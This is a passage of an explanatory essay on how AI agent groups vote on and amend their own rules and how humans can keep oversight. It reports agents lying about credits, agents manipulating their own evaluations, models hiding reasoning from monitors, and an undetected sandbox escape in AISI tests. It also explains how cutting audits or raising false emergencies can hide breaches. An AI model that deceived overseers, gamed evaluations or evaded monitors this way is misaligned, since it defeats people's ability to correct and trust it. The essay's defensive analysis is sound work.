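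By then the removal would also be nearly useless, though this was when the voters were most willing to accept the sacrifice. If a single agent takes 7 of the last 10 fish, the remaining 3 grow to only 6, so that agent goes short in the next round.

The wording of the instructions also changed votes. In another set of 5,760 ballots, Rehm kept a removal law fixed and added short notes to the instructions. In the scarcest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no note, 91% after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% after a note about putting their own survival first. The duty note also promised that the sacrifice would be rewarded, so duty alone may have a smaller effect. Voters recorded an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they saw, so the notes changed what they were willing to do about it.

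### Whether refusing to expel a member is a failure

Rehm describes the vote as the bottleneck that dooms the group, and there is a good case for this in the scarcest lake. Fishing alone can't keep five agents alive there, and under majority voting fewer than one in ten agents survived to the end. If a group had removed one member as soon as the capacity reached 56, while the lake was still full, the other four could have survived.

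Two rounds of delay raise the number of agents who must leave from one to four. Without savings, a full lake of 56 can support four agents indefinitely. After one more round at the old catch of 35, it can support only three, and after two rounds, only one.

The games weakly support this pattern. The group reached the end without starvation in all seven games where it first removed someone in the first three rounds, but in only one of the six where the first removal came in the second half. There were only thirteen games, and nobody assigned groups to act early or late. Groups that were managing well may have been more likely to pass laws early, and might have survived anyway.

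The refusals were arguably not a failure, partly because the experiment counts expulsion as a good outcome even though the expelled agent gains nothing from it. The reserve did much better than extended reasoning when success is measured by how many members remain in the game. Many of the rejected laws would also have removed several members who had broken no rule, and a voter could reasonably refuse that. A note requiring a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning before removal lowered support for removing another agent by 28 points, while a note that the removed agent would not survive lowered it by only 10.

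Agents' willingness to expel others is also dangerous, because an agent trying to remove a rival could exaggerate a shortage to win votes. With everything else unchanged, agents using ordinary reasoning approved removals 50 percentage points more often when the ballot described the most depleted lake than when it described a full one.

Refusing a law that removes members is clearly a mistake only if the group can't support everyone and the law removes no more members than necessary and chooses them fairly. The groups failed earlier, when they did not agree on such a law while the lake was full and nobody knew who would have to go. In the replay, more than half the voters accepted a future removal, which gives some hope that the groups could have agreed. But the replay did not fairly test choosing before anyone knows the result, because the ballot listed what each agent had caught and a careful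 voter could work out who would go. A lottery would give every member the same risk.

For most AI-run institutions, the stakes are lower than at the lake. An agent that loses its share of a computing budget can usually come back when the budget recovers, so suspending it until a set date may save as much as removing it. If ending an agent's run would destroy its work or abandon its customers, the group should treat removal as more serious.

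### Votes in other simulated societies

The agents at the lake rejected most proposals, while those in a simulated town accepted almost all of them. The company Emergence AI ran five such towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of the four. Agents who went to the town hall could propose and vote on laws, which needed 70% approval.

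According to Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. (Angelo's 2026 *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, mistakenly gives this total as the number of votes in favour.) About seven votes were against, so at least fifty proposals met no opposition.

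Emergence AI calls this a rubber-stamp dynamic. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on the experiment, uses the same label for any town with more than 85% of votes in favour, but adds that so much voting suggests real engagement. The agents may have settled their disagreements in conversation and brought only popular ideas to the town hall. A better test would be to plant a harmful proposal and see whether any agent objected.

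A town's approval rate is a poor guide to how well it did. All ten agents in the Claude town survived, with no recorded thefts, assaults or arson. The mixed town had more dissent, but only three of its agents survived. The company's report puts the mixed town's approval rate between 55% and 85%, while the paper puts it close to or below 55%. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and all died within a week.

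The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues found 18 cases in which an agent there asked others for credits and said it had none, although the ledger showed that it did. A group voting on help for members in need should therefore take its figures from the ledger, not from members' statements. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two vote purchases went through across all five towns. These figures come from one representative run per town, with cheaper versions of each company's models, and the company does not claim that the models caused the differences.

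*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) used a different voting method. Its agents read a legal dilemma about AI, and each proposed a rule and then voted for one of the proposals. An agent earned 10 points if its own proposal won. In groups of five copies of one model, some models usually voted for their own proposals, Llama 2 in 87% of rounds and Qwen3 in 74%. In groups of ten different models, no model did so more than 44% of the time.

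This suggests that mixing models makes agents more willing to support others' proposals. But the mixed groups were twice as large, so an agent voting at random would back its own proposal 10% of the time in a mixed group and 20% of the time in a group of five copies. Each model played each dilemma only once in the groups of copies, so Hota and Jokinen ran no statistical tests on those results. The proposals never took effect, and no group could amend a rule later.

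In the Claude town an agent could vote for every proposal, whereas in NomicLaw an agent could support only one and gained points if that proposal was its own. Copies of the same model can therefore appear united in one experiment and self-centred in the other. An operator comparing how often agents agree has to compare votes of the same kind.

The debate before a vote may matter too. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) describes a simulation in which language models played legislators, citizens and other roles, with scripted traumas and hidden agendas, through a budget crisis and a water shortage. A score measured how often the agents used the language of holding on to power, such as proposing to bypass the legislature. With weak rules and open debate, the score was 1.85. It fell to 0.92 when the instructions included a charter about public welfare and minority participation,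 and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also looked for compromises. The number of laws passed rose from two to nine.

A program computes the score by looking for certain kinds of statement, so a charter that taught agents to speak politely about minorities could lower the score without changing how they used their power. The published results also do not include a test of the mediator without the charter, and they rest on few runs. They still make both worth testing in a group whose votes have real effects.

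### When voters make the same mistake

Some votes are partly about facts, such as whether a lake has lost its capacity for good. If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 \approx 0.84.$$

If five voters are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if the voters are five copies of a model that always agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single copy. Raising the threshold would not help, because ten such copies always vote unanimously, and any law that gets six votes also gets nine.

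Most groups lie somewhere in between. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of independent voters,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where N is the actual number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two votes, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth about 3.6 independent voters, and a thousand agents are worth just under five. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that adding agents does not by itself make a majority steadily more reliable if they keep sharing errors.

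Using different models does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

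In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. A group that can identify its best-informed member can therefore do better by following that member than by counting every vote equally.

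Agents built on the same model can vote differently because their interests can differ. At Rehm's lake, five copies of Sonnet 4.5 split three to two over who should leave. Such a split may show who would gain or lose from a law, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the forecast behind it. A designer can learn more from the same number of agents by giving them different evidence and recording each agent's estimate before they talk. For example, one agent could count the young fish while another tests the water.

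Groups usually check close votes, but checking unanimous ones can do the most good when the evidence that all the voters share is misleading enough, according to *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026). So a unanimous vote for a drastic rule is no reason for an AI-run institution to skip the review, especially if every voter relied on the same fish count.

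### What a ballot should show

The ballots at the lake listed only what a law would do immediately. If the removal would happen later, the list left it out, and at most the one-sentence summary mentioned it. A ballot should show what the law does now, what it would do later and under what conditions, and who would be worse off in each case. It should also state when the law expires and how many votes it takes to repeal it.

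Because the laws are programs, the checking program can produce the forecast. It already runs each law on a copy of the current lake, and could also run it on copies with fewer fish or a lower capacity. If the outcome depends on a lottery, the ballot should give each member's chance of losing. If it depends on something the voters can already see, such as who has the smallest savings, the ballot should name the agent who would lose today.

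A more detailed ballot may lead a group to reject a law it needs. In the replay, support for a deferred removal fell from 55% to 33% when the ballot named the agent. Omitting the name might help the law pass, but members who discover the harm only when the law takes effect have little reason to respect the next vote, and agents that learn to pass a law by delaying its harm can pass bad laws the same way. It is better to propose the law earlier and let a lottery decide.

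The ballot's wording also needs protection, since adding one paragraph raised agents' acceptance of their own removal from 34% to 91%. The designer should fix the ballot's standard text in advance and keep appeals for or against the law separate from it. Someone other than the author, preferably running a different model, should check the summary against the code. This check could have revealed that the supposed lottery was not a lottery.

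Suppose an agent at the lake proposes this law while the capacity is still 100: "Each agent may catch 7 fish a round. If the lake's capacity falls below 60, the program draws one of the five agents by lot, and that agent leaves." The ballot could include the following forecast, which assumes that every remaining agent catches its 7 fish.

| If the capacity | What the law does | Who bears the cost | Stock with the law | Stock with a limit of 7 and no lottery |
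|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | Limits catches to 7 | Agents that wanted more than 7 | 100 every round | 100 every round |
| Settles at 65 | Limits catches to 7 | All five, when the fish run short | 65, 60, 50, 30 | 65, 60, 50, 30 |
| Settles at 56 | Removes one agent | Each agent has a one-in-five chance of leaving | 56 every round | 56, 42, 14 |

With the forecast, voters can weigh a one-in-five chance of leaving against the near certainty that the fish will run out for everyone. The forecast also shows a gap in the law, because the lottery never takes place if the capacity settles at 65. The group would then have three more rounds of fishing to agree on something else.

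## Keeping humans in charge of an institution that amends itself

A clear ballot helps agents judge how a law would affect them, but many of the people affected by their rules can't vote. If the ten agents vote to run short jobs first, customers with long jobs wait longer, and any mistake harms the company. Two of Ostrom's eight principles conflict here: that most of the people affected by a rule can take part in changing it, and that outside authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules. A fishing village can satisfy both because the people who make the rules are mostly the people who live off the fish. In an AI-run institution, an authority that let the agents make their own rules could leave most of the affected people without a say.

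### Self-government or outside authority

The case for letting agents govern themselves rests partly on local knowledge. Asaria and colleagues argue that nobody can assign research well from the centre, because little is known about which questions will prove productive, and that knowledge is scattered. In their research society, one lab chose to rebuild another's experiment under stricter accounting. They suspect that to assign that work, a central planner would have had to know beforehand that the accounting was the problem.

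Human approval also has to be fast. If a person took two rounds to approve a lower limit at Rehm's lake after its capacity had fallen to 56, few fish would be left to protect.

The case for outside authority is that agents may understand a scheduler better than anyone in the company and still choose rules that serve their own targets. Törnberg distinguishes collective capability, which is what a group of agents can accomplish, from collective alignment, which is whether it keeps to the goals and limits people have set. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluations became more capable by coordinating, so someone who measured only their results would have seen an improvement, but the agents also organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

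Checking each agent separately may not be enough either, because a group of agents may have goals or abilities that its members lack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls this emergent agency and lists it as a risk factor. The paper sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and one of its case studies is algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations.

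Törnberg proposes dividing the work between people and agents. People decide what the group is for and which risks are acceptable, and they oversee changes to its rules. The agents decide how to pursue the goals, without asking permission at every step. The people in charge must also answer to those affected, so a company cannot decide everything just because it owns the computers.

This division is sensible, but the border between ends and means is hard to draw. A rule like "short jobs first" looks like a means, yet it determines which customers wait. The approval a change needs should therefore depend on both the level of the rule and who could lose by the change.

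### Small amendments that add up

Suppose the scheduler keeps 20% of the budget for customers' urgent jobs, and the agents may change this reserve by up to a tenth of its size without asking anyone. After ten cuts, each of them minor, the reserve is

$$20\% \times 0.9^{10} \approx 7\%.$$

The constitutions that Elkins and colleagues studied give a rough sense of how quickly amendments can add up to a replacement. In a typical year with amendments, the new version has a correlation of 0.98 with the earlier one. If these changes compounded without cancelling out, 31 such years would lower the correlation to about 0.53 (0.98³¹), as much as a replacement does. Agents that made one such year's changes every day would reach that point in a month.

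The warning sign is that the current rules differ more and more from the last full version a person approved. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it will miss this.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a much broader version of this argument. It claims that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power. The argument is about whole societies, so no experiment on a group of agents could confirm it.

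Research City is a mild example of how influence can shift while formal powers stay the same. The mayor wrote each later call for proposals in response to the labs' papers, so the calls narrowed as the labs' work did. Asaria and colleagues note that the specific content came from the labs. This may simply be good management, since the mayor was free to write something else. An operator can watch for a loss of control by counting how often the person in charge rejects or changes the agents' recommendations. If that never happens for months, either the recommendations are excellent or the person is approving them without really deciding.

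### Amendments to the monitors and the voting rule

A change to monitoring can hide its own effects. Suppose the ten agents run 500 jobs a week, 50 of them break a rule, and an auditor checks a fifth of all jobs. The auditor will find about ten breaches. If the agents cut the audits to one job in 25, the auditor will find about two, even though the agents behave as before. People who read the reports may conclude that obedience has improved, which makes the next cut easier to defend. Breaches would have to increase fivefold before the auditor found about ten again.

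A fall in reported breaches just after a cut in monitoring is a warning sign. Another is a proposal that combines an urgent operational change with a change to who may vote, how many votes a law needs or who keeps the records.

There is little evidence on this risk, partly because designers have not let agents try. Rehm's agents could not change the majority rule or the checking program, and the mayor of Research City controls the review. Pitt and Mertzani observed the effect of an amendable membership rule, but in a simulation with far simpler agents. The agents in the July 2026 incident tried to manipulate their own evaluations, but they had no formal power to amend the rules.

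### False alarms and lasting emergencies

An agent that gains from an emergency has a reason to exaggerate one. Suppose a false report of a shortage wins an agent 10 hours of computing time, and the company catches one false report in five. The penalty must exceed 40 hours for the agent to expect a loss, because an 80% chance of winning 10 hours balances a 20% chance of losing 40. Even a larger penalty may not deter an agent that doesn't respond to penalties as a calculating person would.

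Researchers have observed the parts of this risk separately. In Emergence AI's Claude town, agents asked for credits while falsely claiming to have none. At Rehm's lake, voters were far more likely to approve removals when the ballot described a depleted lake. But the program supplied the lake's figures, and the town's agents made their false claims to get help, not to argue for a new rule.

An agent can also raise a false alarm without being dishonest. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a running group of agents whose automatic memory file held three plausible but false entries until an audit. An agent that reloads such an entry could sincerely report a shortage that never happened.

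One warning sign is a gap between what the agents report and what an independent meter shows. Another is a cluster of readings just past the trigger. For example, if an emergency cut applies when less than 40% of the budget remains on the 15th, and the agents often report 39% but rarely 41%, somebody should check the meter.

Emergency powers may outlast the emergency. There is plenty of evidence for this in states such as Israel, which has renewed its state of emergency for decades, but very little in AI-run institutions. The nearest case is a harmless one in the AI Village, where one agent settled, from its reading of the instructions, that another would lead the group for a week instead of a day.

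A temporary measure becomes harder to end when other rules depend on it. If agents trade the hours that an emergency cut has made scarce, ending the cut will disrupt those trades. An operator should therefore look for standing rules that refer to a temporary one, and for renewals that repeat the previous justification without new figures.

### Changes that outrun review

Under majority voting, Rehm's agents made 2,171 valid proposals in 120 short games. A person who spent ten minutes reviewing each one would need about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. Reviewing only the quarter that passed would still take more than two weeks.

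A backlog can build up even if the reviewer is only slightly slower than the agents. If agents adopt 12 amendments a day and the reviewer can handle 10, 60 will be waiting after a month, which is six days' work. Each new amendment must then either wait six days to take effect or apply before anyone has checked it. Some amendments will have replaced others still in the queue, so the reviewer may be studying a rule that is no longer in force.

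Asaria and colleagues observed a flood of funding proposals, though not of proposals to amend the rules, and they warn that a society of agents can produce and fund work faster than anyone can check it. Cuadros and colleagues also list bottlenecks among the limits of human approval. The earliest sign that a reviewer can't keep up is probably that they spend less time on each decision. Everyone can see a long queue, but a reviewer can clear it by skimming and appear to be doing well.

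### Grading approval by level

The people affected by the agents' changes would have no protection if nobody had to approve them, but having a person approve every change would lose the advantages of the agents' local knowledge and speed. The table shows a compromise for the ten agents, in which a change needs more approval the more it could affect outsiders or later votes.

| Change | Example | Who must agree | When it takes effect |
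|---|---|---|---|
| Operational rule, within limits the company approved beforehand | Each share falls from 10% to 8% | Seven agents | At once |
| Operational rule outside those limits, or one that could harm outsiders | Jobs run on another team's computers at night | Seven agents, the company and the other team | After a trial |
| Monitoring rule | The auditor checks fewer jobs | The company and someone who represents the customers | After a test on a copy of the group |
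| Collective-choice rule | A new share needs six votes instead of seven | The company | After 30 days, and not during an emergency |
| Constitutional rule | The agents may set the number of votes themselves | The company's directors and an outside reviewer | At a scheduled review |

The agents may propose any kind of change, since they may be the first to notice a fault, but they should not decide which row their own proposal belongs in. At Rehm's lake, one law's author called it a lottery when it wasn't one, and an author could as easily call a monitoring change routine housekeeping. Someone outside the group should classify each proposal by what it does and put doubtful cases in the stricter row.

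The agents cannot amend the rules in the last two rows, the power of people to suspend any rule, or the list of unamendable rules itself. If the agents could amend that list by vote, they could remove any protection with two votes, one to take it off the list and one to repeal it. Article 79 of Germany's constitution similarly rules out amendments that would abolish the country's division into states or affect the principle of human dignity.

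The program that applies the rules should also refuse any amendment to an unamendable rule, as Rehm's checking program refuses a law that creates fish from nothing. Writing the rule into the agents' instructions is not enough. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which an enforced system of governance cut severe collusion among agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a constitution that appeared only in the agents' prompts brought no reliable improvement.

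### Logs, meters and monitors

People can enforce these limits only if they can see what is happening without relying on the agents. The company should keep the budget meter and the log of jobs and votes, and no agent should be able to edit either. Reviewers also need some separation from those they review. In Research City, the skeptics, agents that test other agents' findings, never exchange messages with the researchers they check.

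Törnberg points out that transparency can make agents more accountable but can also help them coordinate without permission. People should be able to read the whole log, but the agents may not need to.

Cuadros and colleagues say a useful record of a change shows who drafted it, what evidence supported it, who approved it and which version it replaced. Their system never deletes old versions and also keeps failed proposals. By late April 2026 it held 22 version records for 17 resources. A reviewer had found defects in one candidate version and marked it as failed, which is better evidence of real review than a long list of approvals would be. A revised version later passed.

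Human approval did not stop an agent in that system from inventing an analysis of a source it had not read. The incident was recorded, and the operator approved a new principle that agents should abstain when they don't know. Cuadros and colleagues present this as one documented case, without a comparison group, so it doesn't show that human approval works better than automatic tests. They also warn that once a group has run without such records, old errors may already influence it. The records should therefore start before the first crisis.

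Operators often use a second AI model to monitor an agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, which makes this oversight more important, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had tracked the question in tests of new models. It found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

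According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

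In another test, the researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

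Reviewers of an institution that amends itself should rely less on the agents' explanations, because an agent's written reasons for a new rule may be incomplete. They can check the rule without those reasons by reading its code, running it on a copy of the group and comparing the result with the company's own meter.

### Stopping, reversing and slowing down

Somebody must also be able to act on a warning. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of its test design. On 1 October, it announced that it had made the changes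 and could resume most of its evaluation work.

The activity resumed under new rules. Because AISI had published its conditions for ending the pause at the start, it could decide when to end it largely by checking whether it had met them. A company that suspends its agents' rules should also publish its conditions at the start, because otherwise the suspension may last until somebody loses patience.

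Suspending a rule also requires a safe rule to fall back on, since a complete halt can harm members that depend on regular supplies. Reversing a change requires a saved version of the old rule that still works. The company can then restore last month's shares in minutes, but it may not win back a customer who left because of the new ones. Being able to reverse a change is therefore a poor reason to skip review when a mistake would do permanent harm.

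The number of amendments a group can make each week should depend on how much time its reviewer has. If a careful review takes two hours and the reviewer has ten hours a week, the cap should be five. Such a cap gives the agents a reason to pack several changes into one amendment, so each amendment should cover a single subject. Repealing a recent change should not count towards the cap, or a group might keep a bad rule because it had used up its allowance. A separate limit should restrict how far the rules can move from the last fully reviewed version, even through a series of small changes. Rules whose effects take weeks to appear should be changed less often.

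### Two legal models of approval in advance

Lawmakers have faced a related problem with AI products that change after regulators approve them. In December 2022 the US Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets medical device makers submit a "predetermined change control plan". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

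Under the guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one.

The law also protects against small changes that add up. Many makers get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new one with the version the FDA originally authorised.

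The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. It defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the start do not count as substantial.

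These rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

| | US plans for medical devices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What can go ahead without a new review | Changes that match the authorised plan | Changes that the provider foresaw and documented, if the system goes on learning |
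| Who checks the plan | The FDA | Often the provider itself, sometimes an outside body |
| What triggers a new review | A significant change outside the plan | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| Who is responsible after a change | The device's maker | The provider, or whoever made the substantial modification |

Both laws were written for companies that change their products, not for a group of agents that vote on their own rules. The American model suits such a group better, because someone other than the plan's author checks it. If the agents both wrote the list of permitted changes and judged whether it was safe, advance approval would add little. The European rule on responsibility is also worth copying. Whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This fits Törnberg's view that accountability must rest with identifiable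 people or organisations, because agents are easy to copy and replace.

For the ten agents, a plan could read: "Seven agents may set each share between 6% and 12% of the budget, as long as the shares total no more than 100%. They must first run the new shares on a copy of the group. If any customer's job waits more than 24 hours, the previous shares return." This is a conditional rule about changing rules, so it covers only what its authors foresaw.

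### Rules that break and approval that becomes routine

A fixed rule can do harm in an unforeseen crisis. For example, Rehm's checking program, which the agents can't amend, raises any catch limit that would leave an agent without enough to survive. This protects individuals in ordinary years, but at a capacity of 56, once the savings are gone, it would guarantee five agents 7 fish each, which the lake could supply for only two rounds.

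This is a reason to make few rules unamendable and to choose them carefully. A rule about who holds a power is likely to stay useful longer than a rule that contains a number. "The company may suspend any rule" will still make sense after the budget has doubled, but "no agent may use more than 100 hours" may not. People outside the group also need a way to change the rules that the agents cannot change. At Compound, the lending service that could not stop its faulty payments, no outsider had the necessary power at the time.

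Human approval can become a habit. A reviewer who has approved 200 sound amendments will probably read the next one less closely. Cuadros and colleagues add that approval fails when the person cannot evaluate the subject, and that automatic tests are better where the result is measurable and feedback is quick. So the institution should use tests to determine whether a new schedule finishes more jobs. The reviewer should spend the time saved on questions that can't be tested, such as whether making one group of customers wait is acceptable.

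A company can test how closely its reviewers read by planting flawed amendments among the real ones and counting how many they catch. It withdraws each planted amendment before it can take effect. Suppose it plants 20 over a year and the reviewer catches 12. If the agents also submit ten harmful amendments that year, and these are about as hard to spot, about four will get through. The company can then lower the cap on amendments or add a second reviewer. The approval rate alone can't show how closely a reviewer reads, because a reviewer may approve nearly everything either because the proposals are good or because they missed the flaws.

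How agents behave when a rule gets in their way also matters. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The draft is meant to guide the company's model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

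That requirement would help an institution learn. An agent that quietly gets around a bad rule finishes its job but hides the fault, while one that stops and reports the problem gives people a reason to fix the rule. However, stopping leaves some useful work undone, and at the lake a failed task could lead to a member's death. Agents that accept failure therefore need a fast way to reach somebody who can grant an exception.

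Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when THE Journal reported on it, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it. The result from the simulated markets suggests that a written principle will need enforcement.

### One amendment from proposal to decision

Suppose the company cuts the ten agents' monthly budget from 1,000 hours to 850, so each agent's one-tenth share falls from 100 hours to 85. Auditing jobs also uses hours from this budget. Eight agents vote for this amendment: "Until the budget recovers, the scheduler will not audit jobs shorter than an hour. Any six agents may decide what else it need not audit." In their summary, they write that audits use 120 hours a month.

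A person outside the group classifies the proposal first. Although the agents call it a way to save time, its first sentence changes a monitoring rule. Its second sentence changes a collective-choice rule, because it creates a new power and lets six agents use it. This person separates the two changes, and neither can take effect on the agents' votes alone.

The agents get some relief the same day. Seven of them postpone jobs that no customer is waiting for, under a plan the company has already approved.

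The reviewer then checks the figures against the company's meter, which shows that audits use 40 hours a month, not 120. Audits of short jobs take 28 of those hours, so ending them would recover less than a fifth of the 150 hours the group has lost. The error in the summary may have been an honest mistake, but the reviewer records the difference and asks where the 120 figure came from.

The company rejects the second sentence because it would let six agents keep reducing the audits without review, and the shortage doesn't justify that.

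The first sentence has some merit, since short jobs are numerous and seldom do much damage. The reviewer proposes auditing one short job in four, chosen at random by a program that the agents don't control. This saves 21 of the 28 hours. An agent that broke the rules in 20 short jobs would escape notice with a probability of

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%.$$

With only five such jobs, the probability would be 24%. The customers' representative accepts this for minor breaches but not for jobs that handle customers' personal data, so the auditor will keep checking all of those jobs.

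The company tests the revised rule on a copy of the group, with planted breaches, and approves it for 30 days. If the share of audited short jobs that break a rule doubles, full audits resume at once. Otherwise they resume on the 31st day, even if the budget is still 850 hours, unless the company and the customers' representative both approve a new application from the agents that includes the meter's figures.
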